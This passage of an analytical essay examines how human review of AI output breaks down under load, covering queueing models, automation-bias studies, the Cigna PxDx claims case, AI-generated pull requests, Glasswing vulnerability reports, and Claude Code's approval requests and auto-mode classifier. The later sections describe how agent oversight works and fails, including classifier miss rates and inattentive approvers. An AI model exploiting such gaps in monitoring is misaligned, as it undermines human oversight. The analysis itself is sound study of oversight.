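The third result covers a team that is already overloaded. AI can bring the queue under control only if the AI route takes less total human time per task than doing the work by hand, including the corrections. Even then, enough tasks have to go through it. Suppose 1.1 tasks arrive per hour at the team in the main example, which can complete only one an hour by hand. The minimum share for the AI route is

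(1.1 × 1 − 1) / (1.1 × (1 − 0.85)) = 61%

The team has to send well over 61% of tasks through AI, because at exactly 61% utilisation is 100% and waits still grow without limit. Even if every task goes through AI, utilisation is 93.5% and the average wait is almost 14 hours. If 1.2 tasks arrive per hour, the queue keeps growing whatever share goes through AI. If reviewers still spent 30 minutes on each draft but missed errors in 22% of them instead of 15%, the AI route would take slightly longer than manual work, and switching to it would worsen the overload.

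An organisation can easily misjudge whether it meets these conditions, because customers, another department or next year's auditors may have to make the corrections. The team's own records then omit this work, so the AI route looks more efficient than it is. To check, someone has to follow tasks after they leave the team and record which ones come back. The variability is especially hard to estimate because it depends on rare, very long corrections.

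All of these figures are illustrations. Bartolucci and Vivo did not fit the model to records from a real workplace or test its predictions on one, and it leaves out a good deal:

- It treats the team as a single pool of attention, whereas AI may relieve junior staff and overload the few seniors who can judge difficult cases.
- It adds each correction to the original task as if the team did both in one sitting, though in practice an appeal may arrive weeks later.
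- It assumes that tasks arrive independently and at a steady average rate. Bursts would lengthen every wait.
- It assumes that nobody places errors on purpose. People who want to evade moderation can learn what gets little scrutiny and stay just below the threshold.
- It keeps the AI's quality fixed, and the cost of a missed error doesn't depend on how long the reviewer looked. Better models, or reviewers who catch the worst errors first, would weaken the wedge.

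The general conclusions probably hold despite most of these limitations, because they depend on the queueing formula and on corrections taking human time. But neither the crossover at 0.76 tasks an hour nor the 61% figure should guide staffing plans.

### What an overloaded organisation can do

When more work arrives than reviewers can handle, an organisation can spend less time on each item, send fewer items to reviewers, add reviewers, or let items wait. If it does not choose, items wait and the queue grows.

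Spending less time on each review is the easiest response, and it often happens without anyone deciding on it. If the 17 reviewers cut their average from 30 seconds to 24, they absorb the 25% rise and utilisation stays at 82%. People speed up somewhat on their own. In Kagan's *What's in a Queue?* (2026), online workers filled virtual grocery orders that kept arriving as they worked. Just after a new order appeared, they finished jobs about 20% faster, after adjusting for difficulty, and were more than twice as likely to pick an easy one. But a group that could not see the queue or the arrivals was just as fast and accurate over the whole session, so slower stretches seem to have offset the bursts of speed. A manager probably can't count on a visible backlog to produce lasting extra capacity.

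A machine's recommendation does not necessarily save time. In a laboratory experiment, *Algorithm Reliance* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2026) found that people followed an algorithm's advice more often when customers arrived faster. People with an algorithm served customers faster than people without one only when the load was high and the algorithm was good.

Shorter reviews can also change the decisions. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, studied 1.4 million applications to the US patent office, which gives examiners fewer hours per application each time it promotes them. They followed the same examiners through successive promotions and accounted for years of experience. As the time roughly halved, the share of applications granted rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points. Examiners searched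 less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the most laborious rejections. US law requires an examiner to grant a patent unless there is a stated reason to refuse it, so examiners who run out of time tend to grant. Some of the later promotions also reduce supervision, which makes the effect of time harder to isolate, but the earlier ones do not. The study did not involve AI, and examiners have hours for each decision, while moderators have seconds. But an examiner, like a reviewer who can accept a recommendation with one click, has one answer that takes less work than the other.

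If items can wait, reviewers can keep spending the same time on each one. This works well when the surge is temporary and delay does little harm. Taking the quickest items first shortens the average wait, and when Kagan made workers follow that sequence, they made about 30% fewer errors than those who took orders as they came. Under lasting overload, though, the backlog fills with hard items. Suppose the platform's 12,500 posts consist of 10-second and 210-second cases in the earlier proportions. If reviewers take the easy ones first, the backlog grows by 37 posts a day instead of 260. That looks much better on a dashboard, but all 37 are difficult cases.

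Some actions can be undone only for a limited time, and a review after that is useless. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling AI agents, treats the agents' requests for human approval as a queue and compares the average wait with the time in which someone could still undo the action. If the wait is longer, the organisation has to add reviewers, change the rule that triggers requests, or block that kind of action. In the paper's example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a manager, and the software refuses it if nobody answers. This is inconvenient, but if the software approved unanswered orders instead, they would go through without human review whenever managers were busy.

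Sending fewer items to reviewers usually means changing a threshold, which takes minutes but lets more errors go unreviewed. Institutions that receive their work from outside can also turn it away. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, describes a journal that declined a paper without assessing its quality, because submissions had risen dramatically and its reviewing capacity "has not been able to keep pace". Maintainers who receive code changes from strangers face a similar choice. A researcher whose paper is rejected this way at least knows that nobody reviewed it and can try another journal, while someone whose post was removed by software may not know that nobody reviewed it.

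Most of these measures help only once. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) defines the load on reviewers as the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs, and models it growing by a fixed percentage every year. At 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load postpones it by only 11.4 years. A cap on incoming work can do more, because it limits the growth itself. With the load growing at 30% a year, the 17 reviewers would be overloaded in about nine months. To stay at 82% utilisation, the platform would need 22 reviewers after one year and 63 after five.

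Naito assumes that hiring adds about the same number of people each year, so it must eventually fall behind. The growth rates are also assumptions, not measurements, and the claim about hiring has at least one exception. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and that its committee of reviewers tripled to 28,000. But academic reviewers are nearly always unpaid, and those submissions had 75,000 authors, many of them presumably qualified to review someone else's paper. A platform or an insurer has no such supply of reviewers and has to pay for every hour of their work.

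An organization that hires more reviewers also has to train them, which takes time from the reviewers it already has. At the patent office, a more senior examiner must approve junior examiners' decisions. Junior examiners are also slower. The office allows 45 hours for a patent application in artificial intelligence at one of the lower grades and 23 at the highest, so by its own estimate a newcomer does about half as much work as a senior examiner.

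A company can rent more computing power and have another copy of its classifier running at full speed the same day. If the platform with 12,500 posts a day takes three months to recruit and train an eighteenth reviewer, 23,400 posts will be waiting when that person starts. The larger team can clear 460 more posts a day than arrive, so it needs another 51 days to work off the backlog, provided that volume has stopped rising.

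## What happens to reviewers' judgement when time runs short

A busy reviewer who checks each item less may be making sensible use of scarce time. But judgement also gets worse in ways that nobody chooses. Reviewers accept wrong suggestions, get tired, miss rare errors, and adjust to whatever their employer measures. These causes are worth separating because extra staff would reduce tiredness but do little about missed rare errors.

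### Accepting wrong suggestions

Researchers usually measure automation bias by planting errors in a machine's advice. Qazi and colleagues did this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. The doctors, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Their diagnostic accuracy averaged 73%, against 85% for the doctors given error-free advice. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 percentage points, and it was presumably larger on the three cases with flawed advice.

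Experience partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Laws that ask for competent reviewers therefore deal with only part of the problem.

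Neither experiment tested the effect of time pressure. Haste probably makes automation bias worse, since people in the study by Snyder, Keppler and Leider relied more on the algorithm when they were busy. However, following a good algorithm under pressure is often right.

### Tiredness over a shift

In laboratory experiments, people who watch for occasional signals tend to miss more of them as time goes on, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The best field evidence, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024), did not show this effect. The study covered 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in English screening centres. As the experts worked through a batch, they became faster and raised fewer false alarms, and the share of cancers they found did not change significantly. However, a batch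 covered only a few dozen women, so the study is weak evidence about how moderators perform in the seventh hour of a shift.

Most deferral methods assume that a reviewer is equally accurate all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, replace that assumption with a curve. Accuracy first rises while the person warms up and then falls towards a floor:

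during warm-up: w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) × (n/a)²

afterwards: w₂ + (w₁ − w₂) / (1 + e^(k(n − b)))

- n is the number of cases the person has handled in the session. Cases that the AI decides don't add to it.
- w₀, w₁ and w₂ are the person's accuracy at the start, at the peak and at the floor.
- a is the number of cases at which accuracy peaks, and b is the number at which it has fallen about halfway to the floor.
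- k sets how steep the fall is.

With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 cases, the person's accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after 10 cases, and is still 98% after 50. It then drops to 85% after 75 cases and 72% after 100.

The deferral system, FALCON, learns by trial and error. For each case, it uses the image and the reviewer's workload so far to choose whether to decide the case itself or pass it to the reviewer. It earns a reward for each correct answer and a penalty if the share of cases it passes on leaves a set range. It can therefore save the reviewer for hard cases and pass on fewer once the reviewer's accuracy drops.

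Zhang and colleagues tested it on photographs in 100 categories. The table shows accuracy averaged over every possible split of the work between AI and person, after each system had trained on the relevant fatigue pattern.

| Simulated reviewer | Best rival method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly tires | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| Tires normally | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Tires rapidly | 67.4% | 72.4% |

In the main tests on three other image collections, FALCON beat the best rival method by 0.9 to 1.5 points. All the reviewers were simulated, every case tired them equally, and they never recovered during a session. To check the method against real behaviour, Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation using a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings, and FALCON still beat its rivals. But if real reviewers improve as they go, like the English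 screening experts, a rule of this kind would take work away from them when they were performing best. An organisation would have to measure how its own reviewers' performance changes over a session before using one.

### Missing errors because they are rare

Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe showed this in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a single session, where half the cases were cancer, they missed only 12%. False alarms in that session had no consequences for patients, which may account for some of the difference.

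People who seldom find what they are looking for tend to stop looking sooner and to want stronger evidence before raising an alarm. As an AI system improves and makes fewer errors, its reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of them. Someone who approves one request after another from a coding tool is in much the same position. Sending reviewers only the uncertain cases should help, since errors make up a larger share of what they see.

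### Targets that reward speed

England's emergency departments had a target of admitting, discharging or transferring patients within four hours. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) used national hospital records to study its effects. An unusual number of patients left the department just before the four hours were up, and the economists used that spike to estimate what would have happened without the target. The target shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes. It also changed medical decisions, since doctors gave more intensive treatment and admitted more patients to hospital, which ends the measured wait. Even so, deaths among affected patients fell by 14%, most likely because of the shorter waits.

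Speed targets can help where delay is dangerous, but they also push people towards whichever decision closes a case fastest. For most reviewers of automated decisions, that means agreeing with the machine. Measuring items per hour counts a careful approval the same as one made without reading the case.

### When the model is better than the person

A review step can fail even without haste if the machine does the task better than the reviewer. In a Yale trial often cited as evidence for this, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 language models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, or to no AI. The tasks, three for each profession, included revising a financial report, analysing an A/B test (a comparison of two versions of a product) and evaluating a vendor's contract. They took about 26 minutes on average.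 Professionals with more than five years' experience graded the work on a scale up to 7. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable submission and double that for a grade of 5 or higher.

For the tasks that needed only analysis and writing, the graders also marked answers that the models had produced alone.

| Who did the work | Average grade |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| People with AI, all models together | 4.3 |
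| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to 6, and above 6 for the best |

Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model raised the grade for its unaided work by about half a point. The grades of people working with the models stayed at about 4.35 whichever model they used. People improved on the weaker models' drafts, but anyone using one of the strongest would probably have earned more by submitting its first answer unchanged. Newer models did save people time, with each year of progress cutting the time per task by about 8%.

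The participants did the tasks themselves with a chatbot's help, and nobody gave them a finished answer to approve or reject, yet some commentators treat the result as a finding about review. Fuqua (2026), in *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck*, writes that stronger models produce better work "until a human reviewer is added". Many participants may never have seen an answer as good as the one that earned a model a 6, because they could ask about parts of a task instead of submitting all of it at once. An approver who leaves most answers unchanged would also keep most of a strong model's quality, whatever the approver's own ability.

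The cause of the flat grades is unknown, and Merali acknowledges in the summary, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, that the experiment was not designed to find it. The data show no trend in quality, but they may not rule out a small one. In an earlier trial, reported in Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, and a tenfold increase in a model's training compute did raise their grades, by 0.18 standard deviations. In some kinds of work, then, people can evidently pass on some of a better model's quality. The Yale result is a good reason to test whether a review step improves the output, but it doesn't show that review generally makes good output worse.

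### The net effect of review

Reviewers correct some of the AI's errors and spoil some of its correct outputs. The net change in accuracy is

(share of AI errors caught × AI error rate) − (share of correct outputs spoiled × AI accuracy)

Suppose reviewers catch and fix 60% of errors and spoil 3% of correct outputs.

| AI error rate | Points gained | Points lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.0 | 2.4 | +9.6 |
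| 10% | 6.0 | 2.7 | +3.3 |
| 2% | 1.2 | 2.9 | −1.7 |

Review stops helping when the AI's error rate falls below about 4.8%, even though the reviewers are as good as before. Assuming that they still catch 60% of errors is also generous, given the mammography experiment. If they catch only 30% once the error rate is down to 2%, review lowers accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. A reviewer who approves everything has no effect on accuracy, so the organisation pays for the review and gets only a record that it took place.

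Defenders of review reply that an average hides rare, severe errors. In 10,000 decisions with a 2% error rate, the reviewers in the table fix 120 errors and introduce 294. Review is still worthwhile if the average error they fix is more than about two and a half times as harmful as the average error they introduce. That is plausible if they catch wrongly refused operations and their own mistakes mostly delay a payment. But they would have to catch the severe errors in particular, which may be the ones they see least often.

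Review also serves accountability. As Fuqua argues, a control can reduce risk without improving the output, and in regulated work somebody has to answer for the decision. A person can explain a refusal to the claimant, and an employer or a court can hold that person responsible. I find this argument less convincing when the reviewer has had no time to form a view, because the person who signed did not really make the decision.

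### The Cigna claims case

In 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how doctors at the US health insurer Cigna rejected claims. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. A nurse typically screened the claim first, and processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna had found it less expensive to pay for cheap tests than to deny the claims.

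Cigna used software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which it considered the test or treatment necessary. Claims that didn't match went to the company's doctors. Former employees said the doctors rejected these claims in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

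Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through its PxDx system in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or roughly 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. The company expected only 5% of patients to appeal. The former executive who developed the system said that reviewing each claim individually would have meant hiring many more doctors, so the shortage of review time was part of the design.

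One patient who did appeal was a doctor himself. Cigna had refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

Cigna (2023) replied that the press had misrepresented a simple process for paying doctors faster. It said that PxDx was sorting software that used neither AI nor an algorithm and covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. According to Cigna, PxDx denied nobody care because patients had already been treated, and most patients whose claims failed would owe nothing extra because providers in its network should not bill them. In another statement, Cigna added that the system automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked, that doctors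 could resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code, and that its medical directors had no incentive to deny claims. Becker's reported in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* that Cigna also said a physician individually reviewed each mismatched claim, with no more than 50 sent at a time.

Some of this is a fair defence of the matching rule, which follows published coverage policies and concerns small sums, but it is a weaker defence of the review. The 94% are claims that no doctor needed to look at, so the figure doesn't show how doctors treated the rest. Neither of Cigna's statements gives the share of mismatched claims that doctors decided to pay. A limit of 50 claims per batch is also compatible with ProPublica's figures, because a full batch would take one minute at 1.2 seconds per claim.

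Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide whether a treatment was necessary, and Cigna argued that doctors who used PxDx met this requirement. At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He let some plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, with permission to amend them, and removed three plaintiffs because PxDx had not handled their cases. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a case.

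In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx was an algorithm and that the decisions broke federal benefits law. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed another plaintiff, leaving two. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by twelve days later, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), in which the parties proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the two remaining plaintiffs can represent other patients. The existing schedule put the trial on 30 November 2027. A similar class action in Connecticut shares witnesses with this case. As of those August filings, the California court had not decided whether Cigna's form of review was lawful.

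### Why a low override rate proves little

The override rate is made up of the same two quantities as the net effect, added together instead of subtracted:

(share of AI errors caught × AI error rate) + (share of correct outputs spoiled × AI accuracy)

Very different situations can therefore produce the same rate. The figures below are hypothetical and assume that each decision has only two possible outcomes.

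| | AI error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Override rate | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful reviewers | 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Poor system, reviewers who approve nearly everything | 10% | 8% | 0.2% | 1% | 9.4% |
| Middling system, reviewers who change items at random | 5% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 5.9% |

You can't tell from the override rate how accurate reviewers are, even if you also know the system's error rate. If a system is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers change 5% of its decisions, they may have corrected every error or none. When the override rate is high, most of the changes may be mistakes. If the AI errs 2% of the time, reviewers who catch 60% of errors and spoil 3% of correct outputs change about 4% of decisions, and 71% of those changes are mistakes.

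To measure the two quantities separately, an organisation needs cases whose right answer it already knows. It can mix these into the queue without telling reviewers which ones they are, as Evans and colleagues did with their mammograms. This takes up review time, and the planted errors have to resemble real ones. Review times are easier to collect, but they can only rule out a proper review. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer may also leave a file open for five minutes without reading it.

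## Human review of code and security flaws found by AI

Most organisations keep their review queues private, but open-source software projects do much of their reviewing in public, so outsiders can count the submissions waiting for review. AI now produces much of what these reviewers receive, both new code and reports of flaws in old code.

### How a code change gets approved

To change a project's code, a programmer copies it, edits the copy and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the edits to the shared version. The project's tests run automatically. Then a reviewer, usually a project maintainer in open source, reads the changed lines and approves them or asks for changes. After approval, someone with write access merges the edits. A slow review does no direct damage, because the old code stays in place. But other changes are merged in the meantime, and the essay *The Final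 Bottleneck* points out that a pull request that waits too long no longer fits the current code.

Reviewers used to keep up because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it (Osmani, 2026, *Agentic Code Review*). A coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks by itself, can turn a short prompt into a thousand lines almost at once, but people read no faster than before.

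Each line of an agent's code also takes more effort to check, because the agent's reasoning is usually lost when it delivers the code. The reviewer then has to work out the purpose of a change from the result, whereas a human author could explain it. Osmani suggests that agents attach a record of what they were trying to do and which options they ruled out. That would save time, but someone would still have to decide whether the change belongs in the project.

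### The Apache DataFusion backlog

Apache DataFusion, an open-source database query engine, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026), one of its maintainers, says most of the new ones probably came from people who gave an AI agent a short prompt and read little of the output. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Some accounts had submitted more than 500 across GitHub, the site that hosts the code.

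Previously, anyone opening a pull request had to learn the software, its programming language and the project's procedures. Lamb took that effort as a sign of commitment and felt that it earned a careful review. It also kept the numbers down, although nobody had designed it as a filter. Once agents made the effort unnecessary, the project had to write rules to replace it:

- Contributors without write access can have only three pull requests open at a time, not counting drafts, so they have to choose the ones that matter most.
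- Agents may open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight, and maintainers close unsupervised ones more quickly.
- A script labels prolific authors who probably put in little effort. Maintainers close their pull requests if review comments go unanswered or the replies are plainly unedited AI output.
- Tests run on the contributor's own GitHub allowance instead of the project's.

The last rule cut the wait for tests to start, which had exceeded seven hours on the worst days, to minutes. But that wait came from a shortage of computing time, which contributors can supply themselves, while they can't supply a maintainer who understands the system.

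The backlog of pull requests was still growing on 1 December, and Lamb doesn't expect that to change. It might have grown faster without the rules, but there is no way to tell from a single project. The limit of three applies per account, and the number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. About 170 newcomers with three pull requests each would create a backlog of 500.

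Careful review still improves the code that projects accept. After Lamb requested changes, one proposal shrank from more than 1,200 lines to 191, and its effect became much easier to see. This took several rounds of review, for which the project has little capacity to spare. Lamb also rechecks some already approved pull requests, because maintainers increasingly seem to approve whatever a coding agent has approved.

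A project called Pi goes further and automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers don't already trust. This saves the maintainers time but also shuts out the kind of committed newcomers who, in Lamb's view, helped DataFusion grow.

### Code review inside companies

Companies can decide how much code their own staff submit, but many have told them to submit more. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use.

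| Measure | Change with high AI use |
|---|---|
| Median wait for a first review | +156.6% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Average time in review | +199.6% |
| Pull requests merged without any review, human or AI | +31.3% |

The median review therefore took more than five times as long in elapsed time, which includes time when nobody was reading. The increase in pull requests merged without review is relative, so if the share had been 10% before, it would now be about 13%.

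Faros sells software for tracking engineering work. Its data are observational, so other changes in the same period could have contributed. Some of the figures also seem inconsistent. Faros reports 58% more incidents a month and 243% more incidents per pull request. If both figures described the same teams, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half, yet developers merged 16% more of them. The averages probably cover different sets of teams, so I trust the direction of the changes more than their size.

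An independent study of a single company found a similar strain on reviewers but no drop in quality. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief had told them to double their merged pull requests within a year, and after ten months they had nearly done so. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many as before. Automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved without comment.

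Even so, developers did not reverse or repair merged changes more often. Perhaps the automated reviewers made up for the lost human attention, or the human comments had seldom prevented serious errors. Some problems may also take longer to appear than the study lasted. The company was keen on AI and put no limit on its use, so He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

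The loss of human review may be concentrated among a few very productive people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Those with traces of AI use were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to have been formally reviewed by someone other than the author, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", the study's term for the heaviest users of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

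According to Infobae's October 2026 report on a securities filing, the AI model Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September at Anthropic, the company that makes it, and engineers there increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need over 22 hours to read 45 times as much at the same speed.

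Osmani reports that an AI reviewer raised the share of Anthropic's pull requests receiving a substantive review from 16% to 54%. Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect, which suggests high precision but doesn't show how many errors the tool missed.

### From a suspected flaw to a repair

Security flaws need more checking than most code changes, because someone has to establish that the flaw exists before anyone can fix it. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to search for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) describes how a finding normally becomes a repair:

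1. A model finds a possible flaw, and Anthropic adds it to a list of candidates.
2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the flaw, judges whether it is real and how serious it is, and writes a report.
3. The project's maintainer receives the report and makes a separate assessment.
4. If the maintainer agrees, someone writes a fix and the project releases it. Users are still exposed until they install it.

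Reviewers can rule out findings late in this process. In May, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received five Mythos findings described as "confirmed". After hours of checking, one low-severity flaw remained, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German website about AI.

The dashboard gave these totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
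| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The largest backlog was at the start, where about 28,000 candidates had gone to neither a firm nor a maintainer. More than 4,000 confirmed findings had also not gone out as reviewed reports. Some were duplicates, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the real ones.

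The next backlog is with the maintainers. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 findings listed as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more listed as reported to maintainers. The dashboard's figure of 629 fixes is higher because it includes every released fix, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report, as KIberblick explains. By either count, at least 87% of the reported findings had no fix yet.

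Reports are also arriving faster than patches. On 22 May the dashboard showed 1,596 reported findings and 97 patched ones, according to a copy of its text posted by Openwall (2026). Over the next five months or so, Anthropic reported 3,491 more findings and maintainers patched 532, which is more than six new reports for every patch. Maintainers will patch some of the recent findings later, and others will turn out to need no patch, since nobody outside Anthropic had checked most of them before Anthropic reported them.

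Organisations with paid security staff seem to cope better. In May Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. The ledger omits fixes that Glasswing's partners make in their own products, so the open-source figures understate what the project has achieved.

### Who should check the reports

Anthropic and its critics agree that human checking is the bottleneck. In October 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It responded with a service that lets maintainers choose to receive reports straight from the model. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page, the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

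This removes the wait for an outside firm by giving the firm's work to the maintainer. Garrity objects to that in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The curl maintainers had assessed 25 of the 34 published reports to the project. They rejected 19, about three quarters, as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed the other six as low severity. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the curl verdicts come from Stenberg.

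Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the findings reviewed by outside firms were real. Both results can be true. Anthropic's figure covers only the one-sixth of candidates that the firms examined. It also counts a flaw as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it, whereas maintainers care whether there is something to repair. Curl is only one project, so its rejection rate may not be typical.

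Leaving findings waiting creates more work. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and about 1,670 in November. Garrity argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report it first, which wastes any time spent confirming it.

Severity ratings from AI are too unreliable to help maintainers much in deciding which flaws to review first. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, whereas maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

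More checking before a report goes out might help. KIberblick runs a small AI scanning service that cross-checks every finding and sends maintainers a reproducible demonstration. It says that 80% of its 120 findings now have a fix. It sent an average of eight findings to each project, about the same as Anthropic, so the number of reports per project doesn't explain the difference in fix rates. However, the sample is very small, and the site is describing its own method. Anthropic also says it cannot check every finding this thoroughly.

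AI can also write patches for these flaws, but someone has to review those too. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious flaws under varied conditions. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without changing how the software behaved. Some patches passed the tests but did not fix the underlying cause. Newer models may do better, but each patch they submit still adds to a maintainer's review work.

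### Asking permission for every action

Coding agents also run commands on the user's computer, and some commands can delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally required approval before every file edit and command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this meant that users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, although they may simply have preferred another approach. Many had also stopped answering requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

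Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is much clearer than any researchers found among English mammogram readers, perhaps because approving commands was only an interruption to the testers' real task.

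Auto mode replaces most approval requests with a classifier that checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, Claude tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval if it cannot make progress. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans on 14 August 2026, and in late October Anthropic began extending it to most Claude apps.

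The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands in the experiment (89%). The testers had blocked only six of the 116 it allowed, so requiring both checks would have raised the number blocked to 943. When reviewers are this inattentive, having them check every action adds almost nothing to the automatic check.

However, the testers had none of their own work at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the product. The experiment measured only recall, so a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%. Still, even if real users caught three times as many as the testers did, they would catch only 41%. In a separate test, the safety company Apollo Research found that the classifier missed 7% of deliberately hostile examples even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

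Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Auto mode also moves some of the review burden to a later stage. At business customers that adopted it, auto mode users produce about 25% more pull requests, all of which need review before merging.

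## How AI companies review flagged conversations

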